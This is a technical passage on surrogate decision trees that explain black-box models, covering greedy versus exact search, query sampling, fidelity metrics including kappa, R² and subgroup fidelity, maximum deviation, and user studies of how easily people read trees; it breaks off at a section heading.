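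The theorem doesn't give the required size of $n$, and the exact greedy tree may be a poor surrogate. If the model computes the parity of two independent coin-flip features, no first split has any gain, so the exact greedy tree is a single leaf with 50% fidelity.

### The results of 2017

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees on data not used to fit the trees. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which is twice the number of inputs that both the tree and the model classify as positive, divided by the sum of the tree's positives and the model's positives. The table gives their classification results.

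| Data set | Records | Model | F1 fidelity, sampling inside boxes | F1 fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |

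The new method also did better in all six comparisons on models with numerical outputs or control tasks. For example, it cut the mean squared error from 0.64 to 0.40 on a model that predicts student grades. Bastani and colleagues' trees beat both CART and born-again trees with the same number of nodes, at every size, for the diabetes forest and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Their trees also varied less from run to run than born-again trees, and a user study found them readable.

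The largest gain in the table is on the smallest data set, as one would expect if the benefit comes from adding inputs at nodes that few records reach. But that data set has only 97 patients, so a handful of test cases can move the score by several points, and the other five gains range from 0.003 to 0.033. These 2017 results on small data sets are good evidence that querying the classifier helps when records are scarce, but weaker evidence for this particular method of querying, because the baselines did not include TREPAN, which also generates extra inputs for each node.

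### Greedy growth against exact search

More queries don't correct a greedy choice. For example, the inputs to the two-feature parity model might include a third feature that happens to agree with the model's answer 70% of the time. A greedy program would split on this feature first. No single split on either of the other two features would then have any gain, so the tree would stop at 70% fidelity. If sampling noise made the program keep splitting, the tree would need at least eight leaves to match the model exactly, while the best tree ignores the third feature and needs four.

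An exact solver searches for the best tree of a given size instead of choosing one split at a time. Many solvers store the solutions to smaller problems, as in the search for exact copies of forests, and skip any option that provably can't beat the best tree found so far. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the running time of these solvers depends mainly on the number of features and of distinct values per feature. This suits surrogates fairly well, because an analyst can add many queries without adding much running time if continuous features such as income are first rounded into a few bands. But coarse bands limit fidelity, because the tree can no longer place a threshold exactly where the model does.

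A solver also has to compare all its candidate trees on one fixed set of inputs, so it can't generate more inputs for a sparse node as TREPAN does. The analyst has to generate a large sample in advance, and even then only a few inputs may reach a deep leaf.

Speed has long been the main obstacle. The same survey reports that better algorithms and hardware have made general-purpose solvers for this family of problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. It also describes several tree-specific advances from 2025. SPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, uses exact search near the top of the tree and grows the lower levels greedily, which gives nearly optimal trees in much less time. Brita and colleagues developed a method for numerical features with many possible thresholds, and Chaouki and colleagues found a search order that saves memory as well as time. In the example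 with three features, looking one split ahead would be enough to find the four-leaf tree.

Two sources compare exact search with greedy search, but both measure how well the trees predict true outcomes, not how much fidelity exact search would add at equal size. The survey cites gains of a few percentage points in accuracy over greedy trees. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) reports smaller and less consistent differences in test F1 score between the exact solver GOSDT and the greedy program CART. On breast cancer data, GOSDT scored 0.965 and CART 0.944, each with four leaves. On census data, GOSDT scored 0.855 with 12 leaves and CART 0.847 with 13. On iris data, both scored 0.966 with four leaves. On the COMPAS reoffending data, GOSDT scored 0.792 with 20 leaves and CART 0.799 with five, presumably because the larger tree fitted noise in the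 training data.

Exact search might help surrogates more than it helps trees trained on real outcomes. A model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its labels contain none of the noise that real outcomes do, and the analyst can add queries until overfitting is no longer a concern. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) argues that exact algorithms make trees more useful as global surrogates, but it bases this claim on the algorithms' guarantees, not on a measured gain in fidelity. Exact search seems worth trying for a tree of a dozen leaves on a few dozen yes/no features, but greedy growth with queries remains the practical choice for larger problems.

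Greedy programs also differ in how they choose splits. CART tends to favour features with many possible thresholds, since each threshold is another chance of a large gain. CTree first uses statistical tests to find the feature most clearly associated with the model's output, then looks for a threshold. It stops splitting when no association is significant. That rule works for a fixed set of records, but with unlimited queries even a trivial association becomes significant, so the analyst has to set a size limit instead.

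*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of interpreting forests on 67 benchmark data sets and in 11 simulated settings. No method was best for every purpose. For classification, inTrees, which extracts rules from inside the forest, was the strongest overall. CART and CTree trees fitted to the forest's predictions were useful alternatives.

### Class labels or probabilities

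Many models produce a probability and then apply a cutoff to assign a class. The analyst can fit the tree to the classes, with each leaf predicting the most common one, or to the probabilities, with each leaf predicting their average.

If the goal is to explain decisions at a fixed cutoff, class labels are the better target. Suppose a model gives four equally common income bands scores of 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and approves at 0.5 or above. A two-leaf tree fitted to the labels splits between the second and third bands and reproduces every decision. A two-leaf tree fitted to the scores by minimising squared error splits between the first and second bands. The three upper bands then share a leaf with an average of 0.55, so the tree approves the second band, which the model refuses, and its fidelity to the decisions is 75%.

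Probabilities are a better target than labels when the cutoff may change or when people act on the score itself, as when a hospital ranks patients by risk or a lender sets an interest rate. They also help when one class is rare. If a model scores every patient under age 50 somewhere between 1% and 40% and the cutoff is 50%, they all get the same label, so a tree fitted to the labels can't show what raises or lowers their predicted risk.

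Numerical outputs tend to need larger trees, because a tree with one constant per leaf can only approximate a slope in steps. Some methods instead put a small linear formula in each leaf, so the tree needs fewer leaves but each one takes longer to read. One of these methods, SLIM, came closest overall to the forest's numerical predictions in the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues.

### Where the queries come from

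The most realistic inputs are real records. The model provides the labels, so the records don't need known outcomes, and a lender can use every application it has received, including those it declined. With 100,000 applications, a node ten balanced splits down still has about 98, so the analyst may not need to generate any inputs. Generated inputs are mainly useful when records are few or confidential.

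The simplest way to generate queries is to shuffle each feature independently, so that each new input combines one record's age with another's income and a third's debt. TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution, which has much the same effect. Each value is realistic, but the combination may be impossible. The standard example is a patient who is "male and pregnant", which Vidal and colleagues use to describe a branch that no real record reaches.

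Such inputs can take up a much larger share of the tree than of the queries. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women, 10% of the women are pregnant, and a fifth of all patients smoke. The model predicts high risk for pregnant women and for smokers, and low risk for everyone else. Its training data included no pregnant men, and it happens to predict low risk for all of them, even smokers. On real patients, a tree needs only three leaves for perfect fidelity, one for pregnant patients, one for other smokers and one for the rest. After shuffling, pregnant men make up only 2.5% of all queries but half of those in the pregnant branch. The tree now needs a split on sex there, and one of its four leaves describes patients who don't exist. A reader would also conclude that sex affects the model's predictions for pregnant patients.

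With many linked features, the waste multiplies. Most leaves of the exact trees that Vidal and colleagues built served no training record.

A fitted generator preserves links between features better than shuffling does, but not as well as real records. In Bastani and colleagues' mixture, features are independent within each component, so the generator reproduces a link between two features only as far as the components separate the groups involved. With a single component, it is no better than shuffling. Extra queries can't fix this, because the convergence theorem concerns the generator's distribution. They only make the tree converge on splits that suit that distribution rather than the real one. Bastani and colleagues list richer input distributions as future work.

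A fuller version of TREPAN partly remedies this by re-estimating each feature's distribution from the real records that reach a node, provided those records differ significantly from the ones higher up. In the hospital example, every record in the pregnant branch belongs to a woman, so after re-estimation the program would stop generating records of pregnant men. The estimates are least reliable in deep nodes, where few real records remain.

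An auditor may want to query unrealistic inputs, with combinations that the records lack, if they expect the model to be used on a different population or are looking for odd behaviour that an applicant could exploit. To explain decisions about the people the model is already used on, the analyst can use generated inputs to place the thresholds and then prune the tree against the real records, as Vidal and colleagues did.

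## Measuring how well the tree matches the model

Fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree agrees with the model, can be high even for a tree that explains nothing. Suppose a model denies 800 of 10,000 loan applicants. A tree with a single leaf, labelled "approve", has a fidelity of 92%, although it explains none of the denials. A larger tree that misses 300 of the model's denials and denies 200 applicants whom the model approves has a fidelity of 95%, only three points higher.

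| | Tree denies | Tree approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Model approves | 200 | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

### Four measures

Write $a$ for the denials that the tree and the model share (500), $b$ for those the tree misses (300), $c$ for those it adds (200), $d$ for the shared approvals (9,000) and $n$ for the total. Three measures use these counts:

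$$\text{agreement}=\frac{a+d}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c},\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The agreement rate is the basic definition of fidelity. It is easy to explain and works well when the classes are about equally common. When they aren't, it should be compared with the score of the best one-leaf tree.

With denials as the positive class, the F1 score leaves out the approvals on which the tree and the model agree, so it suits a model with one rare class that readers care about. The larger tree scores 1,000/1,500, or 0.67, and the one-leaf tree scores 0. The scores depend heavily on which class is treated as positive. With approvals, they are 0.97 and 0.96.

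Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for agreement by chance. Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if someone shuffled the tree's answers among the applicants. The model denies 8% of applicants and the larger tree 7%, so

$$p_e=0.08\times0.07+0.92\times0.93=0.861,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.95-0.861}{1-0.861}=0.64.$$

The one-leaf tree has a kappa of 0. Kappa is useful for comparing surrogates of models that deny different shares of applicants. If the model and the tree each denied half of the applicants, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

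Published agreement rates can be hard to interpret without such a correction. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) compared four ways of extracting at most four rules from a forest of 500 shallow trees. On average over 14 data sets, the rules disagreed with the forest on between 5.4% and 17.9% of cases, depending on the method. Even the worst method, NodeHarvest, had a fidelity of 82%. But its accuracy on the breast cancer data was 63%, about what one would get by calling every tumour benign, so that agreement may owe little to its rules.

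For a model that outputs scores, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the tree reproduces. If $m(x_i)$ and $t(x_i)$ are now the model's and the tree's scores, and $\bar m$ is the model's average score,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(m(x_i)-t(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(m(x_i)-\bar m\big)^2}.$$

R² and the agreement rate can rank two trees in opposite orders. In the earlier example with four income bands, the two-leaf tree fitted to the scores has an R² of 0.90 but gets a quarter of the decisions wrong. The tree fitted to the class labels gets every decision right, but its R² is 0.59 if each leaf predicts its average score. The right measure is R² when people act on the score itself and the agreement rate when they act on the decision.

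Software may also define R² differently. According to R Documentation, the TreeSurrogate tool divides the variance of the differences between the two sets of scores by the variance of the model's scores, then subtracts the result from 1. This formula ignores any constant offset. If a tree's scores were all 0.1 too high in the four-band example, it would give 1, while the formula above would give 0.81. The tree would also approve the second band, whose score would rise from 0.45 to 0.55, past the cutoff of 0.5. A tree whose leaves predict averages has no overall offset on the rows used to fit it, but it can have one on new data.

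All four measures compare only the outputs of the tree and the model, which Bonasera and Carrizosa call external fidelity. These measures therefore can't detect when a tree agrees with the model for different reasons. "Fidelity" also refers to a different family of scores, used for maps of the pixels that influenced an image model's output. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) found those scores unreliable even on decision trees, where the correct explanation is available.

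### Fidelity by class, leaf and subgroup

Of the 800 applicants whom the model denies, the larger tree sends 300 to a leaf labelled "approve". It therefore cannot explain 37.5% of denials, a serious defect for a lender that must give reasons for them. The tree is wrong about only 2.2% of the applicants whom the model approves. The average agreement of 95% is close to the 97.8% for approvals because approvals make up 92% of the cases.

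Readers of the tree need to know how far to trust each leaf. The "deny" leaves hold 700 applicants, of whom the model denies 500, so their fidelity is 71%. The "approve" leaves together have a fidelity of 97%, but the errors may be concentrated in one of them. Suppose 240 of the 300 missed denials fall in a single "approve" leaf with 600 applicants. That leaf has a fidelity of 60%, while the other "approve" leaves have a combined fidelity of 99.3%. An analyst who knows this can split the weak leaf or attach a warning to it.

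Errors may also fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants belong to group 1 and 8,000 to group 2, with the following counts.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Model's denials | 300 (15%) | 500 (6.25%) |
| Denials the tree misses | 200 | 100 |
| Denials the tree adds | 0 | 200 |
| Tree's denials | 100 (5%) | 600 (7.5%) |
| Fidelity | 90% | 96.25% |

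The model denies group 1 more than twice as often as group 2, but the tree denies group 1 less often than group 2. An auditor who checked the lender for discrimination by reading the tree would get the direction of the disparity wrong, despite the tree's overall fidelity of 95%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that replacing the model with the surrogate changes the gap between two groups' rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Here the tree's denial rate is 10 points too low for group 1 and 1.25 points too high for group 2, so the gap falls by 11.25 points, from 8.75 to −2.5. Missed and added denials cancel out in a signed error, so an auditor needs both counts for each group, as well as the group's fidelity.

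Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how far fidelity in the worst-off group falls below the average. They fitted small decision trees to a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four data sets. For the neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, fidelity in the worst-off of five racial groups was 11.5 points below average. In the other seven combinations of model and data set, the shortfall was between 0 and 3.7 points. The 11.5-point figure is uncertain because the test set had only about 2,000 students and some of the groups were small. Its standard deviation over five repetitions was 2.7 points.

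A small shortfall from the average doesn't rule out a larger gap between groups. For the network trained on census data, fidelity for the worse-off sex was 1.1 points below average but 3.4 points below that for the other sex. Both figures can be right only if the worse-off sex makes up about two thirds of the cases, which in this data set means men. So the group with the poorer explanation isn't always the minority. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted the trees on data with equal numbers from each group, but this didn't reliably narrow the gaps and widened one of them substantially.

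### How many test cases, and which ones

A fidelity figure from a sample has a margin of error. If an analyst draws $n$ test cases at random and finds a fidelity of $F$, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

For 95% fidelity on 1,000 cases, the margin of error is ±1.4 points. The margins for smaller groups are much wider. Only about 80 of the 1,000 applicants would be denials, so the 37.5% of denials that the tree fails to explain would have a margin of almost 11 points. The weak leaf would receive about 60 applicants, and its 60% fidelity would have a margin of 12 points. An analyst who wants figures by class, leaf and subgroup should choose a sample large enough for the smallest of these groups, or draw extra cases from the rare groups and give those cases less weight in the average.

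Since a fidelity test doesn't need true outcomes, a lender can often use a large sample. With 100,000 applications, the margin of error on a measured fidelity of 95% shrinks to 0.14 percentage points.

The test cases must not include any that the analyst used to grow the tree. The program chose the tree's splits to fit those cases, so a tree with enough leaves could match the model on all of them without matching it on other cases.

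Using the test cases to choose between trees causes a subtler error. Suppose an analyst grows 20 trees, each with a true fidelity of 95%, tests them all on the same 1,000 cases and reports the best score. That score would average about 96.3% if the sampling errors were independent. The bias is smaller when the trees resemble one another, but it doesn't disappear. The analyst can avoid it by choosing the tree on one set of cases and reporting its fidelity on another. Balagopalan and colleagues used 50% of their data to train the model, 30% to fit the surrogate, 10% to tune it and 10% to test it. They also kept the model's training cases out of the test, which is wise because a model may have memorised those cases and treat them differently from new ones.

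### On and off the data distribution

Fidelity also depends on the distribution of the test inputs. Suppose a lender's model denies anyone with an income below 40,000 dollars or debt above 40% of income, and the surrogate tree applies only the income rule. If 2% of real applicants have a higher income but debt above 40%, the tree's fidelity on real applicants is 98%. If test incomes are instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 200,000 dollars, and debts uniformly from 0 to 100% of income, 80% of the inputs have an income of at least 40,000 dollars, and 60% of those have debt above 40%. The tree then disagrees with the model on 48% of the inputs, so its fidelity is only 52%.

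The figure for real applicants measures how well the tree explains the decisions the lender makes now. The uniform figure measures how well the tree matches the model across its whole input space, which is closer to what someone copying the model would want to know. Fidelity can also change while the model and the tree stay the same. If the lender attracted more heavily indebted customers and the 2% grew to 20%, fidelity on real applicants would fall to 80%.

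Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found little difference between fidelity on uniform inputs and fidelity on held-out records. They studied attacks that copy a model by querying it, with random forests trained on the COMPAS reoffending data as targets. For two existing attacks, they compared each copy with its target on 3,000 uniform inputs and on the held-out records. The two fidelities were equal to two decimals in 15 of 20 comparisons. The largest gap was 1.00 on uniform inputs against 0.98 on held-out records, for one copy of a forest of 100 trees. They describe the two measures as often "very well aligned".

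That result probably doesn't carry over to small surrogate trees. The copies were random forests whose size wasn't limited to keep them readable, and they matched their targets almost perfectly. The data had only five features, three of them yes/no, so 3,000 queries could cover much of the input space. With dozens of correlated features, a small tree can much more easily match the model on real people but differ from it on other inputs.

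### Cases the model gets wrong

An analyst debugging a model is most interested in its mistakes, which is where surrogates tend to be least faithful. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, fitted trees to small neural networks on four data sets. They used a simplified version of TREPAN that learns from the network's predictions on its training data and makes no extra queries. The table gives the trees' fidelity on all test cases and on those the network got wrong.

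| Data set | All test cases | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery (school admissions) | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars (acceptability) | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The Cars figure probably rests on very few cases, since Lal and Mithal's scores for three methods on the network's errors (0.385, 0.462 and 0.538) match 5, 6 and 7 out of 13. Still, fidelity was lower on the network's errors than on its correct predictions in all four data sets. Errors are also too rare to affect average fidelity much. The network classified 96.2% of the cars correctly, and the tree agreed with it on 97% of those.

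Lal and Mithal attribute the pattern to the training data. A network makes mistakes on new cases partly because it has learned false patterns or had too few examples of some kinds of case. A surrogate fitted to the same data also has few examples of those kinds, so it has little chance to learn how the network classifies them. Full TREPAN, with its extra queries, might do better, but their experiment didn't include it.

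Their own method converts the network into an exact list of rules, which reproduces all of the network's mistakes but can be long. On the Adult data it had 12,802 rules. They also tried dropping the rules that applied to no training case. On the nursery data this removed 38 of 280 rules and left overall fidelity at 98.5%, but fidelity on the network's errors fell to 53.1%. Pruning against the training data can therefore remove rules needed to debug the network.

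### The largest disagreement

A tree that matches the model on all 1,000 test cases could still disagree with it on up to 0.3% of all inputs, at 95% confidence. A larger sample lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. To find the worst case, an analyst has to search the input space instead of sampling it.

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation between two models as the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in a chosen region $C$, which they call the certification set. For a model and its surrogate, this is

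$$\max_{x\in C}\;|m(x)-t(x)|.$$

Wei and colleagues use scores because two class labels can only be the same or different. The region of inputs should contain every input the model might receive, however rare. It can be the whole input space, or everything within some distance of the real records. They designed the measure to compare a new model with an older, trusted one, but the calculation is the same for a surrogate.

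If both models are trees, the calculation is exact and quick. Each tree gives a constant score within a leaf, so the difference between their scores is constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. The program checks every overlapping pair and keeps the largest difference. With 20 leaves in one tree and 50 in the other, there are at most 1,000 pairs.

In this invented example, the surrogate and the model each predict an applicant's probability of denial. The surrogate has two leaves, which predict 0.90 for incomes below 40,000 dollars and 0.10 for the rest. The model is a tree with three leaves. It predicts 0.70 for applicants whose debt is above 40% of their income. For applicants with less debt, it predicts 0.95 if their income is below 35,000 dollars and 0.15 if it is higher. Of the six possible pairs of a surrogate leaf and a model leaf, five overlap.

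| Debt | Income (dollars) | Share of applicants | Model | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 40% | below 40,000 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| above 40% | 40,000 or more | 4% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| up to 40% | below 35,000 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| up to 40% | 35,000 to 39,999 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| up to 40% | 40,000 or more | 70% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, fidelity is 95%, and the tree's scores differ from the model's by less than 0.09 on average. The maximum deviation is 0.75. Calculating it also identifies the applicants affected, who have moderate debt and incomes just under $40,000. They make up only 1% of applicants, so they barely affect the average.

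For a forest, the program has to pick one leaf from every tree, plus one from the surrogate, such that all of them overlap. There are usually too many combinations to check them all, so the program adds one leaf at a time and computes an upper limit on the deviation by assuming that each remaining tree contributes the compatible leaf that would increase it most. If that limit is no higher than a deviation already found, the program abandons the combination. Stopping the search early, as Wei and colleagues did after two hours, still gives a lower and an upper bound on the maximum deviation.

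They tried the measure on US mortgage applications, with an eight-leaf tree as the trusted model. The new model's score was the sum of one curve per feature. Where the new model was more favorable than the tree, the largest differences all involved applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was above 52%. The tree gave them a low chance of approval, but the new model gave a lot of weight to their requests for preapproval. A lending expert might well agree with the tree here. Where the new model was less favorable, the largest differences were in a leaf where the tree gave everyone a 65% chance of approval, while the new model gave lower scores to applicants with low incomes and loans as large as the property's value. These distinctions made sense, and the tree was too crude to make them. A large deviation is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

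For this kind of model and for logistic regression, the maximum deviation was greater when the region extended beyond the test records, so even a search through every test record would have missed the worst case. But the maximum can be too pessimistic. A region with a simple shape may include impossible combinations of attributes, such as a female husband in the census data, and the measure gives an improbable input as much weight as a common one.

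A low maximum deviation would be valuable because it limits how far the model can differ from the surrogate on any input. If a surrogate's score is always within 0.05 of the model's and within 0.10 of a rule that experts trust, the model's score is always within 0.15 of that rule. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no method for explaining an existing model that guaranteed such a limit. Vidal and colleagues' exact trees for small forests do guarantee it, with zero deviation in the predicted class, and so do the trees from Khouna and colleagues' extraction method. Both kinds of tree can be too large to read. Exact search is much harder for a neural network, and an analyst who can only query the model may find a large deviation but can't prove that none exists.

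### What a fidelity report should contain

- the agreement rate, with the score of the best one-leaf tree and either kappa or F1 (naming the positive class), or R² and its formula if the tree predicts scores
- the table of counts for the model's and the tree's answers, overall and for each relevant subgroup
- the fidelity of each leaf and the number of test cases in it
- the source and date of the test cases, and how the analyst kept them apart from those used to train the model and to grow and choose the tree
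- a margin of error for every figure
- fidelity on the model's errors, where true outcomes are available
- the maximum deviation or bounds on it, where an analyst can compute them, with the region searched and the inputs where the largest disagreement occurs

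## What size of tree people can use

Leaves are easy to count, but their number is only a rough guide to how hard a tree is to read, because the effort also depends on what the reader wants to know. The length of a single path matters most to an applicant who was refused a loan, whereas an auditor who wants to understand the lender's whole policy has to read every leaf.

Two trees of the same size can have paths of different lengths. A balanced tree with eight leaves has three tests on every path. A tree with eight leaves that splits off one leaf at a time has seven tests on its longest path. But if each of those tests splits the cases that reach it in half, the average case goes through only about two tests, compared with three in the balanced tree.

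### Following one path and reading the whole tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested how the shape of a tree affects its readers. Their 69 participants were data-mining researchers, computing students and other IT specialists, and 52 completed every task. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds and had 3 to 11 leaves. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

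| Task | Questions | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which features must change for the animal to land in another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property within a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Participants slowed down most when they had to go deeper into the tree to find the answer. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and not when the answer lay near the top. The two effects were closer in size in the last two tasks, which required reading more than one path. People made more errors on deeper questions in every task except classification, though that difference wasn't statistically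 significant.

Leaf count mattered more than depth when participants rated whole trees. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with leaf count and 0.57 with depth. Over 90% of participants found a 4-leaf tree easier than a 10-leaf tree, but participants overall had almost no preference between two 9-leaf trees with depths of 2 and 4.

A smaller study found a similar difference between tasks. *RuleMatrix* (Ming et al., 2018) gave nine people a surrogate of 20 if-then rules, displayed as a grid. They answered most questions correctly and averaged about 74 seconds per task, but took longer when they had to compare several rules and features.

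### Format and vocabulary

A tree may not be the easiest format for everyone. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with two kinds of rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the class for each. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers with tables than with the other formats, and most preferred tables. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment for its finding that participants were less accurate and less confident with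 larger versions.

In Bastani and colleagues' user study, participants did better with a surrogate tree than with a much shorter rule list. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did. The 46 participants, all graduate students with a background in machine learning, answered five questions about diabetes risk using a tree with 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and the corresponding questions using the rule list. They could skip any question they couldn't work out in a minute or two. Their answers were equally or more accurate with the tree, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

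Participants had particular trouble with the rule list's conditional structure. On a question that required them to see that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues. People were faster and more accurate at describing a classifier's behavior when its rules were independent than when they formed a list.

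Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a correct reading of each surrogate gave the right answer about the forest. On the four questions they could check, the tree gave four right answers and the rule list gave three. In a second test, a 15-node tree described a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Participants did at least as well with it as with a set of independent rules, but the difference wasn't significant. The study reports accuracy but no answer times. It also compares formats, not sizes, so it doesn't show that a 31-node tree is as easy to read as a smaller one.

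How a tree is presented can matter as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant equally easy. On average, participants rated a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10 by 1.92 points, a diagram easier than the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful feature names easier than meaningless ones by 1.54. These ratings are opinions, and participants had already used that style of diagram throughout the survey, which probably raised its score.

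Lage and colleagues separated three sources of difficulty in sets of independent rules. They recruited participants online and had them work with the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. The participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether changing one feature would make a difference. The rule sets varied in the following ways:

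- length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines, and 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion
- the number of intermediate concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules use as a unit (1, 3 or 5)
- the number of times the features of the case in question appeared in the rules (2 to 5)

Intermediate concepts affected performance most, then length, then repetition. The order was the same for all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

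If this carries over to trees, a tree with fewer leaves can be harder to read. For example, a single three-of-five split in TREPAN can replace a tree with 20 leaves, but the reader still has to check the conditions and count how many hold. A somewhat larger tree that splits repeatedly on income and debt may be easier to read than a small one that introduces a new compound feature.

Lage and colleagues also summarise an early version of an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used a model that predicts house prices. People predicted its output less accurately when the model was longer and when they couldn't see how it worked.

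A reader can follow a path through a tree, correctly predict the model's output, and still not notice that the output is wrong. Most of the tasks in these experiments test only whether people can work out what the classifier does. Bastani and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can spot errors with their pole-balancing questions. In one, they told participants that the controller's action shouldn't depend on the cart's position, then asked whether the tree had this property. A majority answered correctly, but they had been told what to look for.

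### Who the readers were

Most of the people who read trees in these experiments do not represent patients or loan applicants well. Bastani and colleagues chose machine-learning students because they wanted to know whether data scientists could use the trees to check a model. Such readers already know how a tree works and are used to reading conditional logic.

All of Piltaver and colleagues' participants had some computing background, but the more experienced ones still did better. Researchers with a doctorate in data mining found the unusual property 89% of the time, and students found it 64% of the time. When asked which features must change, a question close to what a refused applicant wants to know, the researchers were right 96% of the time and the students 83%.

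The test conditions were also easier than those in real life. Participants read instructions before each task and had to answer a practice question correctly before continuing. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because everyone knows something about them, and people do better with familiar material. A refused loan applicant gets no practice and may not know how the lender calculates a debt ratio.

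### Tests that a reader can skip

The length of a path can overstate the effort of reading it, because some of the tests may be unnecessary. In the simplest case, a path requires an income below 80,000 dollars and later an income below 60,000, which makes the first test redundant. Bastani and colleagues point out that the tests on a path can always be reduced to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature. A path with nine tests on income and debt can therefore be read as two ranges.

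A test can also be unnecessary when no other test on the path uses the same feature. In the three-leaf loan tree, borrower E's path is "income of at least 40,000 and debt above 40%". The debt alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the tree also refuses everyone with an income below 40,000. A reader of the whole path might think E's income contributed to the refusal.

Putting the debt test at the top would shorten E's path to a single test. But the path of borrower A, who has a low income and little debt, would then include a debt test that has no bearing on A's refusal. The number of unnecessary tests grows with the number of features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. The smallest exact tree checks the signs one after another and has 11 leaves. An applicant who shows only the last sign goes through ten tests, nine of them unnecessary.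 Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva have studied this kind of redundancy in decision trees.

A short program can remove unnecessary features from a path. It ignores each feature in turn, following both branches wherever the tree tests it. If every leaf the case could then reach has the same class, the program drops that feature for good. This takes at most one pass through the tree per feature, so it is quick even for a large tree. None of the remaining features can be dropped, but checking them in a different order might have left fewer. They explain the tree's answer, which may differ from the model's.

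An analyst can also aim for short paths while growing the tree. Piltaver and colleagues suggest scoring a tree by the depths of its leaves, with more weight on the leaves that matter most. Weighting each leaf by its number of cases favours trees that classify common cases near the top. A lender could instead give extra weight to the "refuse" leaves, since refused applicants are the ones likely to read their path.

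Another option is to minimise the number of different features on a path, as a reader can merge repeated tests of the same feature. Let $E$ be the smallest number for which some tree classifies $n$ given cases exactly with at most $E$ different features on any path. One such tree has a depth of at most $2E+\log_2 n$. The construction starts from the shallowest tree that has one branch for each value of a feature. It then replaces each many-way split with a series of threshold tests, arranged so that the branches with the most cases come first. With 1,000 cases and $E=3$, no path has more than 15 tests, and a reader can restate each path as at most three ranges.

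Taken too far, this produces short but useless reasons. In the loan table, a tree that splits only on income can reproduce the model's six answers with four leaves: refuse below 40,000 dollars, approve up to 59,000, refuse up to 70,000 and approve above that. E's path then uses only one feature, but the resulting reason is that E was refused for earning between 59,000 and 70,000 dollars. That range fits one borrower in the table and would probably fail on the next applicant.

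### How large a tree the evidence supports

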